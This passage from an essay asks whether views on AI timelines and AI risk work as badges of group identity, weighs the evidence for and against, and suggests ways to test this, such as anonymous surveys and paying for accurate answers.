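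It is harmless by itself for a group to be recognizable by its AI timelines, since people who read the same evidence tend to reach the same conclusions. Geologists would also be easy to identify by their views on the age of the Earth. But when people hold on to a timeline to stay in good standing with their group, it becomes a sign of membership, which would make it a poor guide to when AI will arrive.

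The psychologist Dan Kahan found that Americans who scored higher on tests of science and numeracy were further apart on the danger of climate change than those who scored lower, apparently because clever people are better at defending their side. The 22 participants in the institute's study were also extremely well informed and extremely far apart, but the institute had picked them for their disagreement, so the study can't show whether knowledge divides people over AI risk in the same way.

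Some evidence counts against the theory that views on AI risk serve as badges of group membership. The AI 2027 authors have moved their dates in both directions and do not appear to have lost friends over it. They have also written with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose timelines are much longer. Some experts in Field's survey worried about catastrophe but also thought people overstate it, a combination that doesn't mark them as belonging to either side.

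Other evidence supports it, including the pressure that sceptical effective altruists have complained about. The reactions to GPT-5 also fit it, since each side drew roughly the conclusions it wanted from the same disappointing product.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. A researcher could ask people for their timelines twice, once with their names attached and once anonymously. If rationalists gave later dates in private and sceptics gave earlier ones, both groups would be changing their public answers to suit their friends. Paying people for accurate answers would also help. In a study published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues paid Americans small amounts for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply, which suggests that many had known the right answer but preferred to give the one that favoured their party.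 Forecasts about AI take longer to check, but the questions could cover the coming year instead of the end of the world.

Following people who change jobs or cities would also be useful. A researcher whose AI timeline shortens by ten years after a month in Berkeley may have learned something there, but if it lengthens again when he moves home, the people around him probably caused the change.
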